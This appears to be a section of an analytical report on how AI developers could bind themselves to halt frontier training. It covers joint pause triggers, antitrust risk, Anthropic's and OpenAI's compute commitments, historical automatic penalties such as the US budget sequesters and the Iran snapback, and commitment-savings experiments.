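Linking the developers in this way makes a mistaken halt more likely but less damaging to each of them. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, independently of one another. A developer that halts only on its own tests has a 5% chance of stopping for nothing. Under the joint scheme the chance is about 19%, because a false alarm at any of the four stops them all. But a developer that stops by mistake along with its rivals loses time without falling behind them, and another company's test may catch a danger that its own tests missed. Developers could therefore accept a more sensitive trigger together than any of them could accept alone.

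Alaga and Schuett worry that a developer could trigger a pause dishonestly, either to hold back its competitors if it is leading or to catch up if it has fallen behind. They suggest open testing and protection for whistleblowers, since such a deception would probably need the help of several teams. They also warn that if developers keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, capabilities could jump when large training runs resume.

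In 2023 they thought people were exaggerating the danger of China catching up. Their reasons were that pauses would be short, export controls limited Chinese access to chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. If the American lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a pause would have to be very short for that reasoning to hold.

### The antitrust obstacle

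Competitors that agree to stop making something, check on one another and punish cheats are, in form, a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example.

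Felstead argues that the legal risk grows with the strength of the promise. A developer that decides by itself to pause has made no agreement, so it faces little risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a contract among the developers, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. A direct agreement to pause carries the most risk, because a plaintiff would use the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that make it work to prove that it exists. Following Schelling's advice to make a commitment as visible as possible would make that evidence public.

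A safety defense might not succeed in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that courts might be more lenient toward a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company could spend years in litigation before it got a ruling, and could owe triple damages if it lost.

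Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were soon sued over alleged antitrust violations. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work could begin without a waiver.

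Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies, alleging an illegal agreement to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. Huamani notes that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. That kind of halt succeeds only in the assurance game.

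Most of the experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption from Congress but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought regulation would be better than any arrangement among the developers. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures already allow more joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

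Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for one as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their position from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls it "a ruse".

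The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead would like the new version to say when courts should judge a pausing arrangement by the rule of reason. That would make a reciprocal promise less risky, though private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. His cleanest solution is a statute that requires every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. He wrote in June 2026 that nothing suggested such a law was imminent.

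## Counting what already commits a developer to keep scaling

Until such a law exists, a developer that wants a binding halt has to commit to it on top of large promises it has already made to others. It may have agreed to pay for data centres that are still under construction, borrowed against future sales, and sold shares to investors who expect rapid growth. These promises rarely require it to train a more capable model, but it may need the revenue from one to keep them, which increases what it gains by continuing. A forfeit works only if it is larger than that gain, so whoever designs the halt has to measure the existing promises first.

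### How capacity and debt bind a company

Economists first studied capacity as a commitment by looking at how a firm could keep a competitor out of its market. *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (Spence, 1977) argued that the firm could do this by building more capacity than it currently needs, because a newcomer would then expect it to raise output and push down the price. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1980) asked whether the firm would actually raise output once the newcomer had arrived.

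Suppose each extra unit of output requires capacity that costs 3 to build and then costs 2 to produce, and that the price would fall to 4 if a rival entered. A firm that hasn't built the capacity won't make the unit, because it would spend 5 to earn 4. Once it has built the capacity, it will make the unit, because it spends only 2 more to earn 4. The rival can work this out and may decide not to enter.

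The investment commits the firm only because it cannot get the 3 back. If it could return the capacity for a full refund, making the unit would again cost it 5, and the investment would not deter the rival. Dixit also showed that, under common assumptions about how firms compete, a firm cannot deter a rival with capacity it would not want to use after the rival arrived.

A developer that rents chips under a take-or-pay contract must pay for them whether or not it uses them, which puts it in much the same position as a firm that has built a factory. Using the chips costs it little more than leaving them idle, so rivals can expect it to use them. The contract has this effect even if the developer didn't intend it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei gave a more ordinary reason for buying early when he said in December 2025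 that Anthropic has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue the compute will bring. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay.

Debt binds a company in another way. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, worried that managers with more cash than good projects would spend it on expansion anyway. They could promise to pay it out as dividends but cut the dividends later. If the company instead borrows money and gives it to shareholders, the managers have to pay the lenders on time or risk bankruptcy. Jensen thought this would restrain wasteful growth.

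The same discipline can work against a halt, because lenders expect repayment on the agreed date even if an AI developer has just found a dangerous capability. But lenders do not care whether the money comes from a new model or an old one. A developer short of cash might even stop training before it cuts anything else, since training uses a lot of compute before it earns anything.

### Money already spent and money still owed

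Suppose a developer has spent $900 million on a training run and needs another $100 million to finish it. The finished model would earn $500 million, but the developer now judges that it would do $600 million of expected harm, which it wants to avoid. It should stop, because finishing would bring in $400 million after the remaining costs, which is less than the harm. The $900 million is a sunk cost, which the developer has lost whatever it does next, so a manager who argues that the company has come too far to stop is mistaken.

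The earlier spending still changes the choice, because it leaves less to pay. Before the run began, the developer would have had to spend $1 billion to earn $500 million, and would have refused even if the model were harmless. Near the end, it gains $400 million by finishing. Dixit makes this point about capacity. The designer therefore has a reason to put the trigger before a large expense, when the developer has less to gain by ignoring it.

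Payments still owed are harder to account for. If the developer will owe the same amount whether it halts or continues, the debt does not by itself make halting the worse choice. But a halt may let it cancel some payments, which makes halting cheaper, or may leave it without enough cash to pay the rest. Suppose it owes $70 billion next year and would earn $90 billion by continuing or $60 billion by halting. Halting costs it $30 billion and leaves it $10 billion short of what it owes. It can cover that shortfall if it has $50 billion in the bank. Without savings or anyone willing to lend to it, it defaults, and its owners may lose the whole company.

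A company that expects to default if it halts has far more than $30 billion to gain by continuing. It could not pay a forfeit large enough to make it halt, and its other creditors might have a claim on the money first. Cash forfeits are therefore likely to be least reliable for the developers that owe the most relative to their reserves. A developer can start again after a false alarm halts it for three months, but not if the halt has bankrupted it, so its reserves limit how long an automatic halt can safely last.

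### What developers owe

Anthropic's stock-market filings contain unusually detailed figures. Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion in compute commitments came from the October 2026 filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that an amendment of 2 November raised the total to $895.4 billion. An amendment of 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion. Most of this is for computing and the infrastructure around it. The table uses the schedule that EconoTimes took from the third version of the filing. The last two amounts and the yearly averages are calculated from these figures.

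| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

A total of $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Revenue at that rate would not cover the first year's payments, even before salaries and other costs. The company told investors in the filing that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

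Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. By June 2026, they had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that it had yet to deliver. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic could escape some of the $900.9 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) finds that 70% of the $630 billion in seven contracts in the October filing, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay it even for capacity it does not use. Other agreements are easier to end. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the company's original contract for SpaceX's chips at more than $40 billion through May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice.

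Anthropic is also starting to equip data centres itself, under five-year leases with rent of $125.2 billion before interest. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders, customers and competitors, so it is hard to guess how they would respond if Anthropic asked for easier terms during a halt.

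OpenAI seems to have less room to stop scaling than Anthropic. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI has infrastructure commitments of $750 billion through 2030, expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, and has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion. Radar Digital is a small trade site, so these figures deserve less weight than those in Anthropic's filings.

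Some compute suppliers also rely on developers' payments to cover their own debts. Oracle, which supplies compute to OpenAI and others, reported in its quarterly filing for November 2025 that it had $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity. These leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, so Oracle would still owe rent if an AI customer left after five years.

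CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, announced in December 2026 that one of its subsidiaries could borrow up to $4.35 billion. *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the lenders' first source of repayment is CoreWeave's contract with Meta. Lenders who rely on a customer's payments have good reason to oppose a clause letting that customer stop paying when a danger threshold is reached, or to charge more for accepting it.

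### What a six-week delay costs

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put off training its next model by at least six weeks. If the $70.7 billion it owes over a year falls due at an even rate, about $8.2 billion falls due in six weeks. Anthropic owes that money with or without the delay and can keep using the chips, so the $8.2 billion is not the cost of the delay.

The delay applies only to pretraining, the long first stage of training, and not to the company's other research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If the $8.2 billion is split the same way, about $6.6 billion of it is for research.

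Suppose the new model would have used a third of the research compute (an invented share). The six-week delay then frees chips that cost $2.2 billion over that period. If Anthropic uses them for work worth 70% as much to it as training the model, such as smaller experiments or serving more customers, it loses about $0.7 billion. If customers are already waiting for capacity, it may lose nothing on the chips.

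A developer could also rent out its spare chips, if its contracts allow that. The market for compute was tight in the third quarter. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion that quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. A developer with spare chips might have been able to charge more for them than it was paying.

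One AI developer already rents chips to another. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX stock-market filing in which the company describes training its next model, Grok 5, while renting other capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

A developer that halts and rents its chips to a rival reduces its own loss but also helps the rival train. If the halt is meant to slow all frontier development, its designer has to restrict who may use the chips or what they may use them for, and either restriction lowers the rent. If every large developer halts together, they all have spare chips at the same time, so the rental price probably falls and each recovers less of what it pays for compute.

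A larger cost of a short delay may be lost time in the market, which the schedule of payments doesn't include. Suppose the new model would bring in an extra $1 billion of profit a month until a rival releases a better one. If the rival keeps to its own schedule, a six-week delay means the model is ahead for six fewer weeks, which costs the developer about $1.4 billion. If the rival also waits six weeks, most of that profit is delayed rather than lost. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

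### Whether a developer can afford to halt

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from the summer of 2026, argues that contracts and shareholders have already ruled out a real halt. It argues that a pause could cause trouble between Anthropic and its largest financial partners, who are also among its largest investors. Once a company has public shareholders, delaying a model also means disappointing quarterly results. Investors then valued Anthropic at $965 billion. PitchBook (2026) calculated that this valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the rate in the third quarter of 2026. By October, bankers and investors expected a stock-market value of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, which presumably requires even more revenue.

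The commentary also traces how Anthropic weakened its safety framework as its value rose. The company was worth about $4 billion when it published the first version in 2023, and $380 billion when it withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026. The timing fits the argument but is weak evidence for it. Anthropic said it withdrew the commitment because competitors were not bound by a similar one. That would have been a problem for a small company too.

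The commentary made one important error when it described Anthropic as having "a balance sheet with no slack". The October filing showed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Tully adds that in the first half of 2026, the company's operations brought in about $3.45 billion more than it spent on operations and equipment. Its share sale in November then raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

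Suppose Anthropic has $200 billion in reserve and makes every payment in the table on schedule. Suppose also that its revenue stays at $68 billion a year and its other cash costs are $15 billion a year, an invented figure. Roughly calculated, its spending would exceed its revenue by about $18 billion in the first year and $64 billion in each later year, so the reserves would last nearly four years. If revenue fell by half at the start, they would last about two and a half years.

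On these assumptions, Anthropic could pay for a halt of several months, but not for one lasting until 2031 unless it renegotiated its contracts or found new money. OpenAI might run out of money much sooner, if Radar Digital's figures are right. The same length of halt could therefore inconvenience one developer and threaten another's survival, which makes it hard to set a single fixed penalty for the whole industry.

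Anthropic's ordinary shareholders also have limited power to object. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported.

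These arrangements protect a decision to halt and a decision to continue equally well. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the Trust, and that Anthropic will not slow down on its own except in small ways. He also describes its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which the company believes it must achieve to keep up with its rivals. If he is right, the founders have the votes to halt but also a strong reason to continue. Even with control of the votes, they still need to please investors, because a company with payments this large may have to sell more shares or borrow again before 2030.

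### What evidence would settle the matter

Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the training delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This seems to support the view that a developer can afford a halt, but investors already knew much of the news from the prospectus, which disclosed a delay of more than a month. Many may also have reasoned, correctly, that six weeks would have little effect on revenue. A better test would be an unexpected halt of six months or more, with no date for restarting. If the share price held up and lenders did not ask for higher interest, the financial pressure to keep scaling would look much weaker than critics suppose.

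The effect on customers matters more than the effect on the share price, because customers provide the cash. The third quarter offers a little evidence. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models were temporarily weaker than OpenAI's then, but Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% over the previous quarter, down from 144% growth the quarter before. Anthropic was still releasing models, though, and business customers might leave faster if they knew that nothing new was coming. Figures on how many customers stay when a developer falls three, six or twelve months behind would help to show how long its income could support a halt.

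Outsiders would also need to see the contracts to learn whether a developer may rent out unused capacity, and whether lenders can demand early repayment if revenue drops or a model is late. A loan that became due during a halt would matter far more than one of the same size repaid on schedule, because the developer would have to find all the money at once.

A developer could settle some of this without halting by publishing a test of its own finances. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. Anthropic could add a case in which it trains no model more capable than its current ones for a year, and report how much cash it would have left after paying its bills. If the money ran out within months, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* would be largely right about the contracts. If the company could last two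 years and still refused to halt for three months, its refusal would need another explanation, most likely fear of losing its place to rivals. A larger reserve or a more flexible compute contract would then do little to make its promise to halt credible.

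## What happened when earlier automatic penalties and triggers came due

Even a developer that could afford to halt might look for a way out of its promise once the halt was triggered. Governments and market regulators have set automatic penalties that came due, and economists have run experiments in which people put their own money at risk. None of these cases involved AI, but in each, someone had to deal with a commitment after it had become inconvenient.

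### Budget cuts that Congress could cancel

In 1985 the US government's deficit was $212 billion, or 5.1% of the country's output. Congress wanted a smaller deficit but could not agree on what to cut, so it passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a maximum deficit for each year, falling from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. In most of those years, if the forecast deficit was more than $10 billion above the target, the president had to order a sequester, an automatic cancellation of spending. Half the savings would come from defence and half from other programmes, and within each half every unprotected programme would lose the same percentage.

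The cuts were a threat in Schelling's sense, since hardly anyone wanted them for their own sake. One of the law's sponsors later said, "It was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester." He wanted the threat of it to force a compromise.

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) describes several weaknesses in the sequester's design. Congress exempted Social Security, Medicaid and many other programmes, so their supporters had less reason to bargain, and the remaining programmes faced deeper cuts. The size of the sequester depended on a forecast made each August. Officials could delay payments so that they fell outside the forecast, or sell government assets, which lowered the deficit for only one year.

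In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism in *Bowsher v. Synar*. The Comptroller General, an official of the legislative branch, issued the final report that obliged the president to cut spending, and the court ruled that such an official could not compel the president to act. Congress repaired the law in 1987 by giving that job to the president's budget office. It also raised the 1988 deficit target from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the balanced budget until 1993. In 1990 it replaced deficit targets with limits on its own spending and tax decisions, which it could control more easily than a deficit that also depends on the economy. The only significant sequester before 2013 took place in 1986, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*.

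Congress tried again in 2011, during a dispute over the limit on government borrowing. The Budget Control Act capped annual spending on defence and on other programmes, and required a committee of members from both houses to find at least $1.5 trillion of savings over ten years. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of those savings, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. The Washington think tank CSIS calls the act a "forcing function" for a broader deal. No deal followed, and the condition for triggering the cuts had clearly been met.

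Congress then postponed the cuts by two months and made them $24 billion smaller. The penalty took effect in March 2013, but Congress raised the caps for every later year that the act covered. The table gives the increases listed in the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019).

| Fiscal year | Increase in defence cap | Increase in non-defence cap | Year of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
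| 2014 | about $22 billion | about $22 billion | 2013 |
| 2015 | about $9 billion | about $9 billion | 2013 |
| 2016 | $25 billion | $25 billion | 2015 |
| 2017 | $15 billion | $15 billion | 2015 |
| 2018 | $80 billion | $63 billion | 2018 |
| 2019 | $85 billion | $68 billion | 2018 |
| 2020 | $90 billion | $78 billion | 2019 |
| 2021 | $81 billion | $72 billion | 2019 |

The increases add up to about $760 billion. The act also let Congress spend unlimited amounts outside the caps by labelling the money as funding for emergencies or overseas military operations. Each time Congress raised the caps, it also extended a separate set of automatic cuts, mainly to benefit programmes. Those cuts were originally due to end in 2021, but by 2019 Congress had extended them to 2029. Time inconsistency would produce this pattern, because restraint is always easier to promise for a later year.

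Cancelling the cuts took a majority in the House, normally 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. But both parties had a reason to cancel them, because the act's designers had made the cuts painful to both so that both would negotiate. Some members insisted on raising the two caps by equal amounts, which made it easier for each side to agree to the other's increase. People who would have gained from a smaller deficit, such as future taxpayers, had no vote of their own.

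An AI developer's board that can waive its own penalty could do so more easily than Congress, because a board needs only a majority of its members and can meet in private. If several developers could waive a joint penalty by agreement, they would also have a reason to do so, since a halt would cost each of them money. The power to waive should belong to somebody who does not gain by using it. Failing that, requiring a public vote for any waiver would at least make outsiders aware of it.

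### UN sanctions that nobody could stop alone

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Under the usual rules, that would have required a new resolution, which needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Russia or China could have vetoed it to protect Iran.

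Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran nuclear deal, made the return of sanctions the default. If a party to the deal notified the Security Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. That required nine votes and no veto, so an opponent of Iran only had to prevent agreement. Diplomats called this mechanism the snapback.

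France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council rejected a draft resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the nuclear deal by six months and lost by the same margin, as Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported. The sanctions that returned that weekend included an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans, restrictions on ballistic missiles and a ban on transferring nuclear technology, according to Massoud (2025), in *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*.

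The reversal probably decided the outcome. Nine members opposed keeping the sanctions lifted. Nine votes would have been just enough to impose new sanctions, but Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed them.

Russia and Iran both disputed that the snapback was valid. According to UN News (2025), the Russian ambassador argued that the three European countries had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes and had imposed illegal sanctions of their own. Iran said the move lacked "any legal or logical justification", as quoted in Mishra (2025), *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote*. The British representative replied that the Council had completed the steps that Resolution 2231 required, according to the United Nations' *10006th Meeting (PM)*.

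The sanctions returned on schedule, but governments still had to enforce them, and a government that considers them void has an excuse not to. The countries that used the snapback also judged that the threat of it had failed to keep Iran within the deal.

The same reversal would work for an AI halt. Suppose a developer has five outside reviewers and, after a worrying test result, two want a halt, two want to continue and one can't decide. The developer continues if it takes three votes to halt, but stays halted if the halt begins automatically and it takes three votes to lift it. The reversed rule is much harder to evade by delay or by persuading one reviewer to abstain. It also makes a false alarm last longer, because the same split would keep the developer halted after a faulty test. If each reviewer could veto a restart, one stubborn reviewer could prolong a mistaken halt indefinitely.

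The snapback had some protection against accidents because a government, rather than a sensor or test, had to trigger it, but this also meant that a government had to be willing to do so. A developer could copy this design by letting any one of several outside bodies start a halt and requiring wider agreement to restart. It would have to write down exactly who may start a halt and what steps must come first, or someone could challenge the halt with the kind of argument that Russia made.

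### A stock-market halt that may have hastened the fall

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far, to give investors time to calm down. China introduced one on the first trading day of 2016, after a crash the previous summer. It was based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A rise or fall of 5% from the previous day's close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% stopped it for the rest of the day.

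Prices fell from the opening bell on 4 January. Trading stopped at about 13:13, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), and when it resumed, prices quickly fell to the 7% limit. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening. By then share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. The Chinese securities regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

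Critics argued that the threshold had attracted the selling it was meant to prevent, which economists call a magnet effect. The Conversation's *China's stock market is in for a turbulent 2016* explained that the prospect of a halt gave some shareholders a reason to sell sooner.

Suppose a share closed yesterday at 100 yuan and now trades at 96. Its owner expects it to recover to 96.50 this afternoon if trading continues, but thinks she will get only 93 tomorrow if trading is halted first. If the chance of a halt is *h*, waiting is worth 96.5 − 3.5*h* to her, so she sells at 96 if *h* is more than one in seven, even though she expects the price to rise if the market stays open. Her sale lowers the price a little and makes a halt more likely, which gives the next owner a stronger reason to sell. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the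 day. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the two trigger levels were too low and too close together.

It is uncertain how much of the fall the rule caused. Prices were already dropping on 4 January while the first limit was still far away. Investors also had another reason to sell, because a six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January and some analysts expected those shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). The regulator's spokesman said the rule was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. Later research has not settled whether there was a magnet effect. If there was one, it would best explain why the fall deepened so quickly from 5% to 7% once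 trading resumed.

A developer that expects a long halt at a capability threshold has a similar reason to hurry as it gets close. It might finish a training run before the next scheduled test, release a model early, or move its best researchers to work that the halt would not cover. A short pause at a slightly lower threshold, meant as a warning, could set off this rush. Unpredictable test dates would make the rush harder to time, and a wider gap between the two thresholds would leave more time to act on the warning.

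The Chinese regulator was able to drop a harmful rule in a day because it had kept the power to do so. Congress used the same kind of power to escape cuts it had imposed on itself for a reason. Outsiders can find it hard to tell these cases apart at the time, because whoever cancels a commitment will usually say it was doing more harm than good.

### People who put their own money at risk

Governments use these devices too rarely for anyone to measure how often they work. Economists have therefore tested simpler ones on individuals by offering a device to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who received no offer. Three of the best-known experiments took place on or near the Philippine island of Mindanao.

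Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered bank customers a savings account that stayed locked until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, so the lock was its main attraction. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account to pay into for six months. If they then passed a urine test for nicotine, they got the money back. Otherwise, the bank gave it to charity. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered people an account that committed them to regular deposits. They chose their own penalty, which the bank would give to charity if they fell three deposits behind.

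| | Locked savings | Smokers' deposits | Regular deposits with a chosen penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the offer | 710 | 781 | 423 |
| Accepted | 202 (28%) | 83 (11%) | 114 (27%) |
| Average effect of the offer | 411 pesos (about $8) more in the bank after a year | 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more people passed a surprise test after a year | 429 pesos (about $10) more in the bank by the goal date |
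| Those who fell short | Half made no deposit after the first; 56 of the 62 who chose a target amount had not reached it within a year | 66% failed the six-month test | 55% defaulted |

The average effects, which include people who refused the offer, were large compared with what people did otherwise. The locked account raised savings by about 81% of their earlier level, although a third group, who only received a visit encouraging them to save, did well enough that the average difference between them and those offered the account could be due to chance. Among smokers who received no offer, between 9% and 15% had quit after a year, depending on how one counts those who missed the test. Yet most of the smokers who signed up and most of John's savers failed.

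The smokers could decide how much to put at risk as they went along. Those who eventually passed made about 21 deposits on average, and those who failed made about seven. By the halfway point, only about one in ten of those who failed was still making deposits. Their forfeits stayed small because they stopped making deposits once their resolve weakened. A developer that promised to build up a penalty fund over several years could also stop paying in, so it should pay the whole sum at the start.

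Measurement was also a problem. The bank scheduled the six-month test up to four weeks ahead, so a smoker could pass by quitting for a few days. Giné and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a surprise test at 12 months, when no money was at stake. A few test strips turned blue, a colour that was not on the scale, probably because of a tuberculosis medicine. The researchers counted these as failures, but the bank refunded one such client, who would have lost his money if the forfeit had been fully automatic.

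### Why the penalties were too weak

John attributes the defaults to people underestimating how impatient they will be. In her model, saving means giving up some spending now for a larger benefit later, but when the time comes to save, people count that benefit at only a fraction of its value, and the penalty has to make up the difference.

Suppose a saver must give up 60 pesos of spending today for a benefit worth 100 pesos tomorrow. If she counts that benefit at 30% of its value, it feels like 30 pesos, so saving feels like a loss of 30, and any penalty above 30 makes her save. But suppose that when she signed up, she expected to count the benefit at 50%. A penalty just over 10 pesos would then have seemed enough, so she agreed to 11. When the time comes, she would rather lose 11 pesos than 30, so she pays the penalty and doesn't save, which leaves her 11 pesos worse off than if she had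 made no commitment.

The results fit this account fairly well. About 80% of the savers chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed, which was 150 or 250 pesos depending on their goal. Of the 63 who defaulted, 35 never made a second deposit. People who showed signs of impatience but said they felt little temptation were more likely to sign up and default. Those who said they felt strong temptation tended not to sign up, but chose larger penalties if they did.

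Bad luck explains some defaults but probably not most. Emergencies such as illness struck about 3% of households a week, far too few to account for the 31% of savers who stopped right after their first deposit. Arguments at home may explain more of the defaults, since savers with less say over the household budget defaulted more often. Some people may have been finding out what regular saving involved. Defaulting cost about a day's wage, and 71% of those who defaulted did not ask for the account again.

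A larger penalty is not a simple solution. In John's model, a saver who loses her income has to default however determined she is, and a larger penalty increases her loss. Someone with good self-control and an unreliable income might sensibly refuse any penalty large enough to keep her saving. A false alarm creates the same difficulty for a developer.

John also compared earlier experiments and found that often fewer than half of the people who signed up followed through. One clear exception was Kaur and colleagues' study of data-entry workers, who met their targets 97% of the time. The workers chose cautious targets, but the researchers set the penalty, which was half of the day's earnings.

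### From individuals to companies

Some of these findings about savers are a poor guide to companies. A company has lawyers and accountants to work out what a contract will cost, and several people have to approve a large decision. It may also have trouble keeping promises for reasons other than impatience, as the flood-plain example showed. The share of people who accepted these offers is therefore almost no evidence of how many AI developers would accept a binding halt.

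The savers' mistake of choosing too small a penalty seems more likely to carry over to AI developers, because it requires only a wrong forecast. A developer that sets its own forfeit must guess how much it will gain by continuing with a model that does not yet exist. If it guesses too low, the forfeit will be too small to make it halt. Managers may also prefer a small forfeit because, like the savers, they can then make the promise while appearing to risk little. If so, an outsider should set the minimum, using its own estimate of what the developer would gain by continuing.

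In other respects companies are probably harder to bind than savers. The managers who sign may have left by the time the penalty is due, and their successors can renegotiate with the other party, whereas John's bank simply closed the account and charged the fee. A saver who fails also bears most of the loss herself, but a developer that continues may do harm that its own losses don't reflect.

Loans whose interest rate rises when a company misses an environmental target would be a closer comparison. They would show whether companies also choose penalties near the minimum, and how often companies pay the penalty because it costs less than meeting the target.

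## Writing the trigger and allowing for wrong measurements

A lender that charges more when a borrower misses an environmental target has to agree with the borrower beforehand which figure counts, who measures it and when. A developer that wants an automatic halt has to settle the same details. If it only promises to stop "if the model becomes dangerous", someone will have to decide whether the model has become dangerous just when the company has the most to gain from deciding that it hasn't.

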